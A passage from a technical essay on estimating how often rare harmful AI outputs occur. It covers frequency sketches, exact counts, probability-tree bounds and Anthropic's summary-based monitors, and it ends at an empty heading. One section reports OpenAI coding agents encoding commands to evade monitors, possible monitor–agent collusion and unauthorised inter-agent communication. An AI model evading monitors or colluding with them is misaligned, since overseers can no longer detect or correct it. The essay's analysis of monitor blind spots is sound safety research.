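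A Count-Min estimate is thus always a valid upper bound. Unlucky hash functions can only make it looser, whereas an unlucky sample can make a sampling-based bound false. A developer who publishes a Count-Min estimate every month also needs no Bonferroni correction, because none of the upper bounds can be false.

The probability δ applies to a single key. If a monitor looks up 1,000 suspicious phrases in a table with five rows, up to about seven of the estimates may exceed the true count by more than εN on average. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 are within the margin, the monitor needs ln(1,000/0.05) ≈ 9.9 rows, rounded up to ten. The error bound also assumes that whoever chooses the inputs does not know the hash functions.

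### Which way each summary errs

The upper bounds in the following table can support a claim that a key is rare, and the lower bounds can support a claim that it is common.

| Summary | Error in the estimate | Upper bound for a stored key | Upper bound for an absent key | Lower bound for a stored key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra–Gries | Never too high | Estimate + (N − C)/(k + 1) | (N − C)/(k + 1) | Estimate |
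| Lossy Counting | Never too high | Estimate + Δ | εN | Estimate |
| Space-Saving | Never too low | Estimate | Smallest counter | Estimate − recorded excess |
| Count-Min | Never too low | Estimate | Estimate (stores no keys) | Estimate − εN, with probability at least 1 − δ |

The most likely mistake is to assume that a key missing from a Misra–Gries summary never occurred. Its estimate is zero, but that is only a lower bound. Even if a summary contains no dangerous phrases, each one could have occurred up to (N − C)/(k + 1) times.

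Space-Saving can lead to the opposite mistake, because a key that arrives near the end of the month can take over a large counter and appear among the most frequent keys after a single occurrence. Metwally and colleagues guard against this by checking whether the estimate minus its recorded excess is still above the threshold.

### The 50 harmful outputs

A Misra–Gries summary with 1,000 counters can undercount by up to 100,000,000/1,001, or about 99,900. If the harmful key is absent at the end of the month, the summary alone guarantees only that H is at most 99,900. A 1% random sample with no harmful outputs gives a bound of about 298.

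To guarantee that the key still has a counter at the end, the monitor must keep the largest possible undercount below 50. That requires k + 1 to exceed 100,000,000/50, so k must be at least 2 million. The estimate would then be between 1 and 50, and adding the largest possible undercount, calculated from the counters, would give an upper bound between 50 and 99.

For Count-Min, suppose ε is one in a million and the table has five rows. Each row has e × 1,000,000, or about 2.72 million, cells, so the whole table has about 13.6 million. The chance that an estimate exceeds the true count by more than 100 is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.67%. The estimate for the harmful key is therefore certain to be at least 50, and has at least a 99.3% chance of being no more than 150.

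| Summary | Memory | Upper bound on the harmful key's count |
|---|---|---|
| Misra–Gries | 1,000 counters | Up to 99,900 if the key is absent |
| Misra–Gries | 2 million counters | 50 to 99 |
| Count-Min | 13.6 million cells | 50 to 150, with a probability of at least 99.3% |

The position of the Count-Min estimate within its range depends on the rest of the traffic. If every harmless output had a different key, each cell would count about 37 of them, and the smallest of a given key's five cells would count about 30. The harmful key's estimate would then be close to 80. A phrase that never occurred would have an estimate of about 30, so we could not use the table to show that it was absent. If the harmless traffic consisted of only 1,000 very common keys, the harmful key would almost certainly share its cell with none of them in at least one row, and its estimate would be exactly 50.

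These amounts of memory are not large by current standards. At four bytes a cell, the Count-Min table takes about 54 megabytes. But N is the number of key occurrences processed, which may far exceed the number of outputs. If the monitor counts phrases and each output contains 500 of them, N rises to 50 billion. Keeping the permitted excess at 100 then requires about 6.8 billion cells, or 27 gigabytes. Misra–Gries would need a billion counters to guarantee keeping a phrase that occurred 50 times.

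A monitor can also reduce N by summarising only the outputs that a classifier has flagged. The classifier described earlier flags about 100,045 outputs in the month, including 45 of the 50 harmful ones. With 1,000 counters, a key absent from the summary can have occurred at most 99 times among the flagged outputs, and 2,223 counters are enough to guarantee that a key with 45 occurrences keeps its counter. However, the bound does not cover harmful outputs the classifier missed.

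All these figures depend on the harmful outputs sharing a key. If each had a different phrase, the monitor would have to look up 50 phrases and add the results. Count-Min's permitted excess would allow each estimate to be as high as 101, so the total could reach 5,050. The monitor would also have to know which phrases to look up, since Count-Min cannot list the keys it has counted. Other lecture notes from the University of Utah describe the common remedy of keeping a separate short list of the keys with the highest estimates. A key that accounts for one output in two million would not get onto such a list.

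### Why rare keys need so much memory

As an example of a task these algorithms do well, Bose and colleagues describe a network operator who wants to know which users take up more than 1% of the traffic. With only 99 counters, the operator can list every user above 2% and nobody below 1%. With 990 counters, the 2% threshold falls to 1.1%.

The number of counters needed to track a key is roughly one divided by the key's share of the stream. Tracking a user with 1% of the traffic takes about 100 counters, and tracking the harmful key, which makes up one output in two million, takes about 2 million. Manku and Motwani suggest setting the permitted error at a tenth or a twentieth of the frequency of interest, so a lower frequency also requires more memory under their rule.

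No other rule for updating the counters could avoid this. Suppose a stream consists of k + 1 keys that occur equally often, and the summary has k counters. At least one key has no counter at the end, so its estimate is zero although it occurred N/(k + 1) times. Misra–Gries therefore has the best possible guarantee for an algorithm of this type. Bose and colleagues also show that making random choices reduces the error by only a constant factor. A randomised algorithm with 1,000 counters still has an expected error of about 17,000 for some key in some streams of 100 million outputs.

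A different argument applies to every summary, whether or not it uses counters. Cormode starts with exact answers, using a stream of N different keys, once each, followed by N copies of a single key. If that key was among the original N, it makes up slightly more than half of the stream, and otherwise it makes up exactly half. An algorithm that always identifies a key with more than half of the stream could therefore test whether any given key was in the original set. Its memory must hold enough information to reconstruct the whole set, so it has to grow in proportion to N.

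The same reasoning works when the summary is allowed some error. Suppose that 500,000 keys occur 200 times each, for a total of 100 million outputs, and that the summary never underestimates a count or overestimates it by more than 100, so ε is one in a million. All 500,000 keys then have estimates of at least 200, and every other possible key has an estimate of at most 100. Looking up every possible key would therefore recover the full set, so different sets must produce different summaries. If there are a billion possible keys, the number of possible sets is about 2 to the power of 6.2 million, so the summary needs at least 6.2 million bits. In general, the argument uses 1/(2ε) keys, so memory must grow in proportion to 1/ε. Allowing a small chance of failure, as Count-Min does, lowers the minimum by only a constant factor.

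Random sampling scales in the same way, but reading an output takes far more work than keeping a counter. A million counters take up a few tens of megabytes and limit the count of an absent key to 99, while a million reads take nearly 17,000 hours and give a limit of about 300. Unlike the counters, however, a reviewer can recognise harm that nobody anticipated.

### When a few keys dominate

Real traffic is often uneven, with a few keys accounting for most of it, and this makes the errors much smaller than the general formula suggests. Each run of step 3 in Misra–Gries removes occurrences of k + 1 different keys. At most j of these can be among the j most common keys, so at least k + 1 − j must come from the rest. If all the other keys together occurred R times, then

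d ≤ R/(k + 1 − j).

*Space-optimal Heavy Hitters with Strong Error Bounds* (Berinde, Cormode and colleagues) proves nearly the same bound for both Misra–Gries and Space-Saving, and shows that no counter-based algorithm can improve on it by more than a small constant factor.

Suppose 500 busy accounts produce 99% of the outputs in the running example. With 1,000 counters, the undercount is at most 1,000,000/501, or about 2,000, instead of 99,900. The harmful key could still be absent from the summary, but the bound on its count would be 50 times tighter.

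The number of counters needed to keep the harmful key depends on how steeply the frequencies fall. If the second most common key occurs a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, about 2,200 counters are enough. If the second occurs half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on, a stream with 5 million distinct keys requires about 590,000 counters. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this second pattern.

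A developer can benefit from such a pattern without assuming it, because the bound (N − C)/(k + 1) uses the counters' actual total, C, at the end of the month. If that total is 99 million, the undercount is at most 999.

### Combining summaries from many servers

A large AI service runs on many servers, each of which handles only part of the traffic. Sending every key to one place would be slow, so each server can keep its own summary and send only that.

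Count-Min tables are the easiest to combine. If all the servers use the same hash functions and table size, adding their tables cell by cell gives exactly the table that one server would have produced from all the traffic. The monitor can also remove a flag from a Count-Min table when reviewers overturn it. The University of Utah's *Frequency Approximation* notes that, unlike Misra–Gries, Count-Min keeps its guarantees when some entries subtract 1, provided that no key's true count becomes negative.

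To merge Misra–Gries summaries, the monitor adds the counts for each key, which may leave more than k keys. It then subtracts the (k + 1)th largest count from every counter and discards those at zero or below. Suppose two servers keep two counters each, and one reports A 5 and B 3 while the other reports A 4 and C 2. The sums are A 9, B 3 and C 2. Subtracting the third largest count, 2, leaves A at 7, B at 1 and C at 0, so C is discarded.

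The bound remains valid after this step. Subtracting c lowers no key's count by more than c, while the k + 1 largest counters together lose (k + 1)c. Each unit of undercount is therefore still matched by at least k + 1 occurrences missing from the counters, as on a single server, and the monitor can use (N − C)/(k + 1) with the combined N and the final C. Cormode reports that such merges can be repeated any number of times and in any order. To merge Space-Saving summaries in the same way, the monitor first converts each one to a Misra–Gries summary by subtracting its smallest counter from all its counters.

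Merging therefore does not reduce accuracy. If 100 servers each summarise a million outputs with 1,000 counters, each server's summary may undercount a key by up to 999. The merged summary may undercount it by up to 99,900, the same as a single 1,000-counter summary of the month's 100 million outputs.

Sharing the summaries unaltered can compromise privacy, since a list of accounts or phrases may reveal what particular people did. Holland adapts Space-Saving to protect privacy by adding random noise to each counter and withholding keys whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. The noise can push an estimate below the true count, so the upper bound is no longer certain. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, adding 2.3 to the published estimate restores an upper bound for that key at 95% confidence. The threshold removes the keys with the lowest counts, which are the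 most important ones for monitoring rare harm.

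## Exact counting as a check on samples and summaries

Frequency summaries save memory but allow some error in every count. An exact count avoids that error, often with few extra resources, and can also show whether a summary is working properly.

### The cost of counting and the cost of judging

If a developer has defined a harm in advance and a classifier judges every output, the tally needs only one counter. A 27-bit counter can hold any number up to 134,217,727, which would be enough for the running example even if all 100 million outputs were harmful.

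Almost all the expense comes from running the classifier. Suppose it is a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per output, at $1 per million tokens. Judging the whole month's outputs would cost $100,000, while judging a 1% sample would cost $1,000. Replacing the exact counter with a frequency summary would not reduce the cost, because the classifier would still have to judge every output.

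Memory is a concern only when there are a very large number of keys, or when nobody can list them beforehand. If each key takes 16 bytes and its count takes 4, the running example needs at most 2 gigabytes, even if every output has a different key. Counting 500 phrases in every output could take up to a terabyte, compared with 27 gigabytes for the earlier Count-Min table. A terabyte exceeds most computers' working memory but fits on one disk.

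Whether a disk is good enough depends on how soon the monitor needs the answer. In *The Online Event-Detection Problem*, Bender, Berry and colleagues (2018) study security systems that must report every key as soon as it reaches a set count, with no false reports. A benchmark from the US Department of Defense and Sandia National Laboratories sets that count at 24, however long the stream is. The paper shows that any such system needs storage roughly in proportion to the length of the stream, and that tolerating some false reports saves little storage. It also rules out random sampling, which inevitably misses some keys.

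If the answer can wait until the end of the month, the monitor can write every key to disk and sort the list, which puts identical keys next to each other. Immediate reporting is harder because a disk is fast at adding new records but slow at looking up a key's earlier count. Bender and colleagues mention a computer that indexed every connection on a 600-gigabit-per-second network but could not report events as they happened. They note that a system with a single disk can take in hundreds of thousands of items a second, compared with about 19,000 phrases a second in the running example.

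Their own method uses a series of increasingly large Misra–Gries tables, with the larger ones on disk. When a table would normally subtract from its counters, it passes the subtracted occurrences to the next table instead of discarding them. In one version, the system may take longer to report a key, by up to a fixed fraction of the time the key took to reach the threshold. With a fraction of 10%, the system would report a phrase whose fiftieth occurrence came 20 days after its first within two more days.

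A developer who keeps the month's log can count every phrase exactly and needs a compressed summary only to get answers faster. Compression is more useful for a developer who cannot keep the log, for instance because they have promised to delete users' conversations.

### Recounting the keys that survive a first pass

Misra and Gries designed their algorithm to be followed by an exact count. The first pass leaves up to k keys with counters, including every key that occurred more than N/(k + 1) times. These may also include rare keys that arrived near the end of the log. In a second pass over the log, the monitor counts each surviving key exactly and removes those below the threshold.

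The eight-output stream from the previous section, A B A C A B A D, left only A with a counter. If a ninth output arrives with the key E, the first pass ends with A at 2 and E at 1. The second pass counts four As and one E. Since the threshold is 9/3 = 3, the monitor keeps A and removes E. B occurred twice, more often than E, but the second pass does not count it because B lost its counter in the first pass.

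The same would happen to the harmful key in the running example if the first pass used only 1,000 counters. The second pass would give exact counts for up to 1,000 keys, probably all of them harmless, and the limit on the harmful key would stay at 99,900.

The second pass gives the combined total for all the dropped keys, which is N minus the sum of the survivors' exact counts. This total cannot tighten the limit on any one dropped key. That limit is the number of subtraction rounds, and the total is never smaller than that because each round removes at least one occurrence of a key that later drops out. The total can help if the 50 harmful outputs have 50 different phrases, because it limits all of them together.

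A second pass is more useful when the key to count is already known. If a reviewer finds a dangerous phrase in a random sample, a search of the whole log gives its exact count without a first pass. That count is 50 if all the harmful outputs contain the phrase. The search takes far less compute than running a classifier on every output again, but it misses harmful outputs that express the same content in different words.

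### Testing a summary against an exact tally

A developer can also run an exact tally beside a summary for a limited time. One hour of the running example contains about 139,000 outputs, so exact counts for every key take less than 3 megabytes. At the end of the hour, the developer compares the summary's estimate with the exact count for every key. A Misra–Gries estimate must never be above the exact count, and a Count-Min estimate must never be below it.

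A single violation of either rule proves that something is wrong. The fault may be in the summary or in the tally, or the two may have received different outputs. Count-Min's other guarantee, that an estimate rarely exceeds the true count by more than εN, is harder to test because it allows some exceptions. With five rows, an average of up to about seven in 1,000 estimates may exceed that limit. Finding 100 in 1,000 would be suspicious but would not prove a fault, because keys share the same hash functions and their errors can occur together. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a correct table produces 100 or more is at most 6.7%.

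A programmer can easily introduce a fault into the variant of Count-Min that uses "conservative updating", which reduces overestimates by adding 1 only to the smallest of a key's cells. *Conformal Frequency Estimation using Discrete Sketched Data with Coverage for Distinct Queries* (Sesia, Favaro and Dobriban, 2023) describes this as updating only the row with the smallest value. When several cells tie for smallest, the program must raise all of them. If it raised only one, a new key with two empty cells would then have cells of 1 and 0. The estimate is the smaller value, so the key would be counted as zero although it had occurred once. Comparing the estimates with an exact tally would reveal the mistake almost immediately.

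Sesia and colleagues used exact counts to test their method on DNA from the virus that causes COVID-19. They estimated how often each sequence of 16 bases occurred. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequences, few enough to track exactly, so they could check the estimates against the true counts.

A summary that agrees with exact counts during a test may still fail at other times. Suppose each cell of a Count-Min table can count only to 65,535 before returning to zero. The table would pass a one-hour test on a key that occurs 1,000 times an hour. Over the month the key would occur 720,000 times, but its estimate could never exceed 65,535, so the estimate would be far too low to serve as the upper bound it is meant to be.

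If a fault would show up in at least 5% of hours, testing 59 hours chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching it. However, no number of one-hour tests would reveal the overflow, because the developer would start each one with an empty table. The tests would also fail to reveal outputs missing from the log, because both the tally and the summary would omit them.

### Calibrating intervals with exact counts

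The guarantees of frequency summaries hold for any stream, including one an adversary has arranged to cause the largest errors. They are often much looser than they need to be for ordinary data. Sesia and colleagues keep exact counts for some of the keys and use the errors they observe there to draw tighter intervals around the rest. Their method belongs to conformal inference, a family of techniques that set the width of an interval from past errors. It works with any frequency summary and has four steps:

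1. Count the keys of the first n outputs exactly. This is the warm-up period.
2. Pass the remaining outputs to the summary, while continuing to count exactly any key that appeared in the warm-up.
3. For each warm-up output, compare the summary's estimate for its key with the exact count over the same outputs.
4. Find the error that at least 95% of the warm-up outputs do not exceed, and allow for an error of that size around every later estimate.

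Step 4 goes slightly past 95% of the ranked errors to allow for the new key. With 5,000 warm-up outputs, it takes the 4,751st smallest error rather than the 4,750th. If the next key comes from the same source as the warm-up outputs, its error is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true count.

In simulations, the paper used 5,000 data points as a warm-up and passed another 95,000 to a Count-Min table with three rows of 1,000 columns. The standard analysis of such a table allows an overcount of up to about 258 at 95% confidence. Calibration can show that typical errors are smaller, but its simplest form keeps the Count-Min estimate as the upper bound and improves only the lower bound, and a better lower bound cannot support a claim that a harm is rare. The paper also describes two-sided intervals, which can lower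 the upper bound, but the new bound holds only with some probability, whereas the original Count-Min bound is certain.

That probability is an average over the data and over a key drawn at random from the same source, so common keys count far more than rare ones. Sesia and colleagues illustrate this with a source in which one key makes up 95% of the data and a vast number of others share the rest. A method that is always right about the common key and always wrong about the others would still meet the 95% guarantee.

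A safety monitor chooses a key because it is dangerous, so the average may not apply to it. Suppose every harmless output in the running example has a different key, and the monitor uses a Misra–Gries summary with 1,000 counters. The 5,000 warm-up keys almost certainly never occur again, and the summary correctly estimates zero for each of them. The method finds no errors, so it allows for none and gives an interval of exactly zero for any new key that is absent from the summary.

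This interval is right for nearly every key, but it is almost certainly wrong for the harmful key, which occurred 50 times and is very likely to be absent too. The original Misra–Gries limit of 99,900 is extremely loose but true. The monitor would count the harmful key exactly, and so avoid the error, only if a harmful output appeared in the warm-up, which has about a 0.25% chance of happening.

Sesia and colleagues offer two stronger guarantees. One is 95% coverage within each group of keys, where keys are grouped by how often they occur. Setting a 95% limit for a group requires at least 19 warm-up outputs from it. If the harmful key were the only one that occurred between 10 and 100 times, collecting 19 outputs would take a warm-up of about 38 million outputs, and by then the monitor would already be counting the key exactly.

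The other guarantee is that, on average, the intervals are right for at least 95% of the distinct keys in a set of queries, counting each key once however often it occurs. This gives rare keys much more weight. In simulations, intervals built for the weaker guarantees tended to be right for fewer than 95% of distinct keys, and the stronger method corrected this. But a dangerous key can still be among those with a wrong interval.

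All three guarantees also assume that the data would be equally likely in any order. The researchers could ensure this by shuffling their data. A monitor watching live traffic cannot shuffle future outputs, so the guarantees can fail if a harm begins after the warm-up.

### OpenAI's count of alerts from its coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is the closest published case to an exact count of severe misbehaviour. In March 2026 the company reported that it monitored about 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at moderate severity. It had access to each agent's reasoning and actions as well as the conversation.

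The count of alerts has no sampling error, but an upper bound on severe cases must also allow for those in unmonitored sessions and those the monitor missed. If there were 30 million sessions, the unmonitored 0.1% would be 30,000 of them, and the count does not rule out a severe case in every one. The unmonitored sessions were also not a random sample, since most came from custom or local setups.

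For the monitored sessions, the limit depends on the monitor's recall for severe cases, which OpenAI has not published. If the monitor misses cases independently, recall replaces the sampling fraction in the earlier bound on H, which gives the limits in the table.

| Recall for severe cases | 95% limit on severe cases in monitored sessions | Limit including all unmonitored sessions |
|---|---|---|
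| 90% | 1 | 30,001 |
| 50% | 4 | 30,004 |
| 10% | 28 | 30,028 |
| 1% | 298 | 30,298 |
| Unknown, possibly zero | None | None |

If the monitor has even modest recall, almost all of the limit comes from the unmonitored sessions. A developer who had logs of those sessions could lower the limit with little work. If reviewers checked a random 3,000 of the 30,000, made no mistakes and found no severe cases, the limit for the remaining sessions would be about 28 severe cases.

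The assumption that misses are independent is less secure. Some of the agents OpenAI caught had encoded their commands to get around monitors, and an agent that does this well may go unnoticed every time. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots, or even cooperate with them. OpenAI staff have acknowledged this concern and said that other monitors, including older models, also check each session. If some kind of severe misbehaviour escapes all of them, recall for it is zero and the count gives no upper bound on how often it occurs.

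The 1,000 moderate alerts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many were correct. With 30 million sessions, a false-positive rate of 1 in 30,000 would produce that many alerts even if no agent had misbehaved. The monitor could also have graded some severe cases as moderate. People could check for both errors by reading all 1,000 sessions, which would be far less work than reading any of the random samples discussed so far.

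The count also covered only monitored coding traffic, and the attack on Hugging Face described earlier took place outside it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research work. The March figures could therefore have been accurate and still given no warning of the attack.

OpenAI now aims to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, including training and evaluation. As coverage widens, the number of alerts may rise even if the agents behave no worse, so comparisons over time need separate counts for each kind of work. They also need separate counts for each level of severity, because a single total can hide a rise in serious cases. In one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while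 the rate of more serious cases rose sharply.

OpenAI also says its current monitor would have detected the early signs of the attack and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If we treat this as one planted case that the monitor caught, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is at least 5%. The test is also weaker evidence about attacks OpenAI has not yet seen, because the company expanded its monitoring after learning about this one.

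### Adding up the probabilities of possible replies

For a single prompt, a developer with access to the model's probabilities can also calculate exactly how likely a reply is, even if the model has not produced it. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible replies form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the model begins with an unlikely token one time in 1,000, and then continues with a particular harmful reply one time in 100, that reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

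The lower bound from Nazeri and colleagues, described earlier, is the total probability of the harmful replies they find in this tree. They treat a reply as harmful once it contains harmful content, whatever follows, so they can stop there and count the whole branch. The tree is too large to explore completely, so their program first searches the branches most likely to contain harm. They compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies, and favour branches where the activity resembles that on the harmful ones. If this method chooses branches poorly, the bound is looser but still valid.

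In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small openly available model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their method showed that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to 0.052. That upper limit implies a sample of about 69 complete replies. If the true probability were 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, sampling would need about 2.4 million replies on average to find a harmful one.

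The result depends heavily on the model's settings. It applies at a temperature of 1.0, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Lowering the temperature makes less likely tokens rarer, and at 0.2 the lower bound for the same prompt was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The bound also depends on the definition of harm. In these tests, a program marked a reply as harmful if it contained any of three keywords. In another test, about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one marked reply first warned that such hacking is illegal and then named a common networking tool. The sum is an exact lower bound on the probability of a reply that contains a keyword. It is a lower bound on the probability of harm only if every marked reply is harmful. A false alarm can therefore make the bound wrong, though a missed harmful reply cannot.

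The method gives no useful upper bound, because any harmful replies could be in the unexplored part of the tree. An upper bound requires keeping track of that part too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the total probability among replies known to be acceptable, those known to be harmful and those not yet resolved. The probability of harm is at least the harmful share and at most the harmful and unresolved shares combined. The program always examines the most probable unresolved branch next, and at each step the two limits move closer together or stay the same.

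Suppose the program has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 90% and harmful ones totalling 0.01%. The probability of harm is then between 0.01% and 10%. To certify in another case that the probability of harm is at most one in two million, the program would have to find acceptable replies with a total probability of at least 99.99995%.

Listing enough replies to get a useful upper bound is rarely practical when replies are long. If a model writes 100 tokens and always chooses between two options, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the most likely reply has a probability of only 0.6%, and it takes about 31 million replies to cover half of the total probability. A real model has many more options at each step. The upper bound may still be useful for some prompts that lead to short or highly predictable replies.

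Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. Their exact method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. They still needed random sampling to draw conclusions about more than individual prompts. They applied the exact method to prompts drawn at random from a collection designed to provoke harmful replies, and concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of the collection was risky.

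## Summaries written by language models

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described two systems in which a language model summarises outputs in prose for people to read. Unlike Misra–Gries and Count-Min, neither system has a proven bound on its errors.

### From single interactions to usage reports

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Some misuse of such a system does not show in any single interaction. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Other harms were ones that nobody had specified in advance, which a classifier trained on known harms may miss. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a method for finding both:

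1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. The original may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report describes the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
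3. The model assigns the report to a harm tier, following definitions and examples in its instructions. The tier helps determine which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the interactions it cites and others chosen at random.

The instructions also tell the model to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions do not cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

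If each report in the running example covered 200 outputs, there would be 500,000 reports. Reading them all at five minutes each would take nearly 42,000 hours, so people would never read most of them. A harmful output in a low-tier report would probably stay unseen.

The same gap affects Anthropic's test of the tiers. Sumers and colleagues compared the tiers with reviewers' judgements, but reviewers opened the original interactions only when they agreed that a report looked suspicious. If a report left out the harm, the reviewer had no reason to look further, and the missed harm would not lower the measured recall.

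### Accuracy and completeness

The model that writes a usage report receives only the summaries, so it cannot report anything they omit. Anthropic's staff therefore compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from real users and from internal testers trying to provoke misuse. They graded the summaries "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no" on accuracy (nothing was invented) and completeness (everything important was captured). They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough.

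The post does not give the number of summaries rated. If 2 of 100 were incomplete, the 95% upper limit on the omission rate would be about 6%, and if 20 of 1,000 were, it would be about 3%.

Suppose the omission rate is exactly 2% and applies independently to each of the 50 harmful outputs. On average, one summary would leave out the harm, and there is a 36% chance that none would. If one did, and the later steps caught every harmful output whose summary mentioned the harm, they would find 49. The developer could then conclude with 95% confidence that H is at most 52.

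However, the validation doesn't show that the 2% rate applies to the 50 harmful outputs. A 2% rate over the whole month would mean 2 million incomplete summaries, which could include all 50. Even if every summary of a harmful output omitted the harm, the overall rate would rise by at most 0.00005 percentage points. A random check of 1,000 interactions would have a 0.05% chance of including any of the 50. Anthropic's check included deliberate misuse by testers, but the published figures combine it with ordinary use.

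Harmful content could be easier or harder to summarise than ordinary content. A model told to look for harm may give it priority. But a dangerous 200-token passage makes up only 0.1% of a 200,000-token interaction, and its author may have disguised it.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, provide some evidence from Anthropic's other summarisation system. They checked the summaries of 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half from those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, but they usually kept the more harmful ones. This is encouraging, although if the true accuracy rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the flagged conversations would arise by chance about 8%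 of the time. Existing tools could also recognise the flagged conversations, whereas summaries are most needed to reveal harm that those tools miss.

Another test in the same paper gave the opposite result. The researchers generated about 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics and measured how often Clio assigned them to the right topic. It did so for 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which may also have lowered the quality of the artificial conversations, and partly to overlapping topics. Assigning a conversation to the wrong topic is different from omitting harm from its summary, but an evasive summary could hide harm in either test.

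### Clio and its minimum cluster sizes

Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user at a time, while Clio looks for patterns across many users. Claude summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. Claude then names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside.

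In its ordinary research use, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Anthropic explains that a topic few people raise might be specific to individuals and so reveal something about them. A final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Clio has found misuse that a classifier judging one conversation at a time would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also exposed gaps in the classifiers, which had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

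A pattern with only 50 occurrences is much harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish Clio's minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, uses a minimum of 50 chats as an example. With that minimum, Clio would keep a cluster of exactly the 50 harmful outputs, but would remove it if even one were placed in another cluster. Reviewers of Clio's clusters found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them. If each harmful output independently had a 3% chance of being placed elsewhere, all 50 would stay together only 22% of the time. Unrelated conversations could still bring the cluster up to the minimum size, but if all 50 harmful outputs came from one account, Clio would remove the cluster for having too few accounts.

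A harm can occur more than 49 times without appearing as a cluster, because Claude may describe the same behaviour in different ways and split it across several clusters. If 500 harmful outputs fell into 11 clusters of about 45 each, Clio would withhold all 11 clusters.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This stops Clio from discarding a cluster of harmful outputs, but those outputs may still not form a cluster. The paper's runs on Claude used samples of 25,000 to 2.3 million conversations, which could easily miss all 50 harmful outputs.

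Processing the whole log would avoid that loss. The paper estimates that this would cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations of average length, or about $49,000 for 100 million at 2024 prices. But the harmful outputs could still go unnoticed in a larger cluster. If Clio made 10,000 clusters, the average one would contain 10,000 outputs. Even if all 50 harmful outputs fell into one cluster of that size, there would be only about a 22% chance that the summaries Claude reads to name the cluster included any of them.

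Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They keep the number of clusters secret because publishing it could reveal how much coordinated activity might escape notice.

### Later changes and errors in the other direction

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which describes a pilot that let three outside groups design studies of Claude's use. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster may combine different activities. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, which would hide more rare patterns. Before giving the results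 to the three groups, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed. The redacted material included descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

According to the same appendix, the descriptions can exaggerate harm. Clio's instructions slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. If a question requires Claude to identify a fault in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. As a result, a cluster's name may describe its most worrying conversations better than its typical ones.

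A count based on cluster names could be too high or too low, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and notes that the original accuracy figures apply only to descriptions of a conversation's topic, not to judgements of the model's behaviour. It recommends measuring frequency with classifiers that assign conversations to fixed categories, and using clusters to show what each category contains.

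Fixed categories also make it possible to recover some withheld counts. In Anthropic's example, the reported figures for a cluster of 100 conversations are 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must have high frustration. A monitor could use the same subtraction to find how many conversations Claude had put in a withheld harm category. The result would be an exact count of Claude's labels, some of which may be wrong.

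### Whether summaries improve detection

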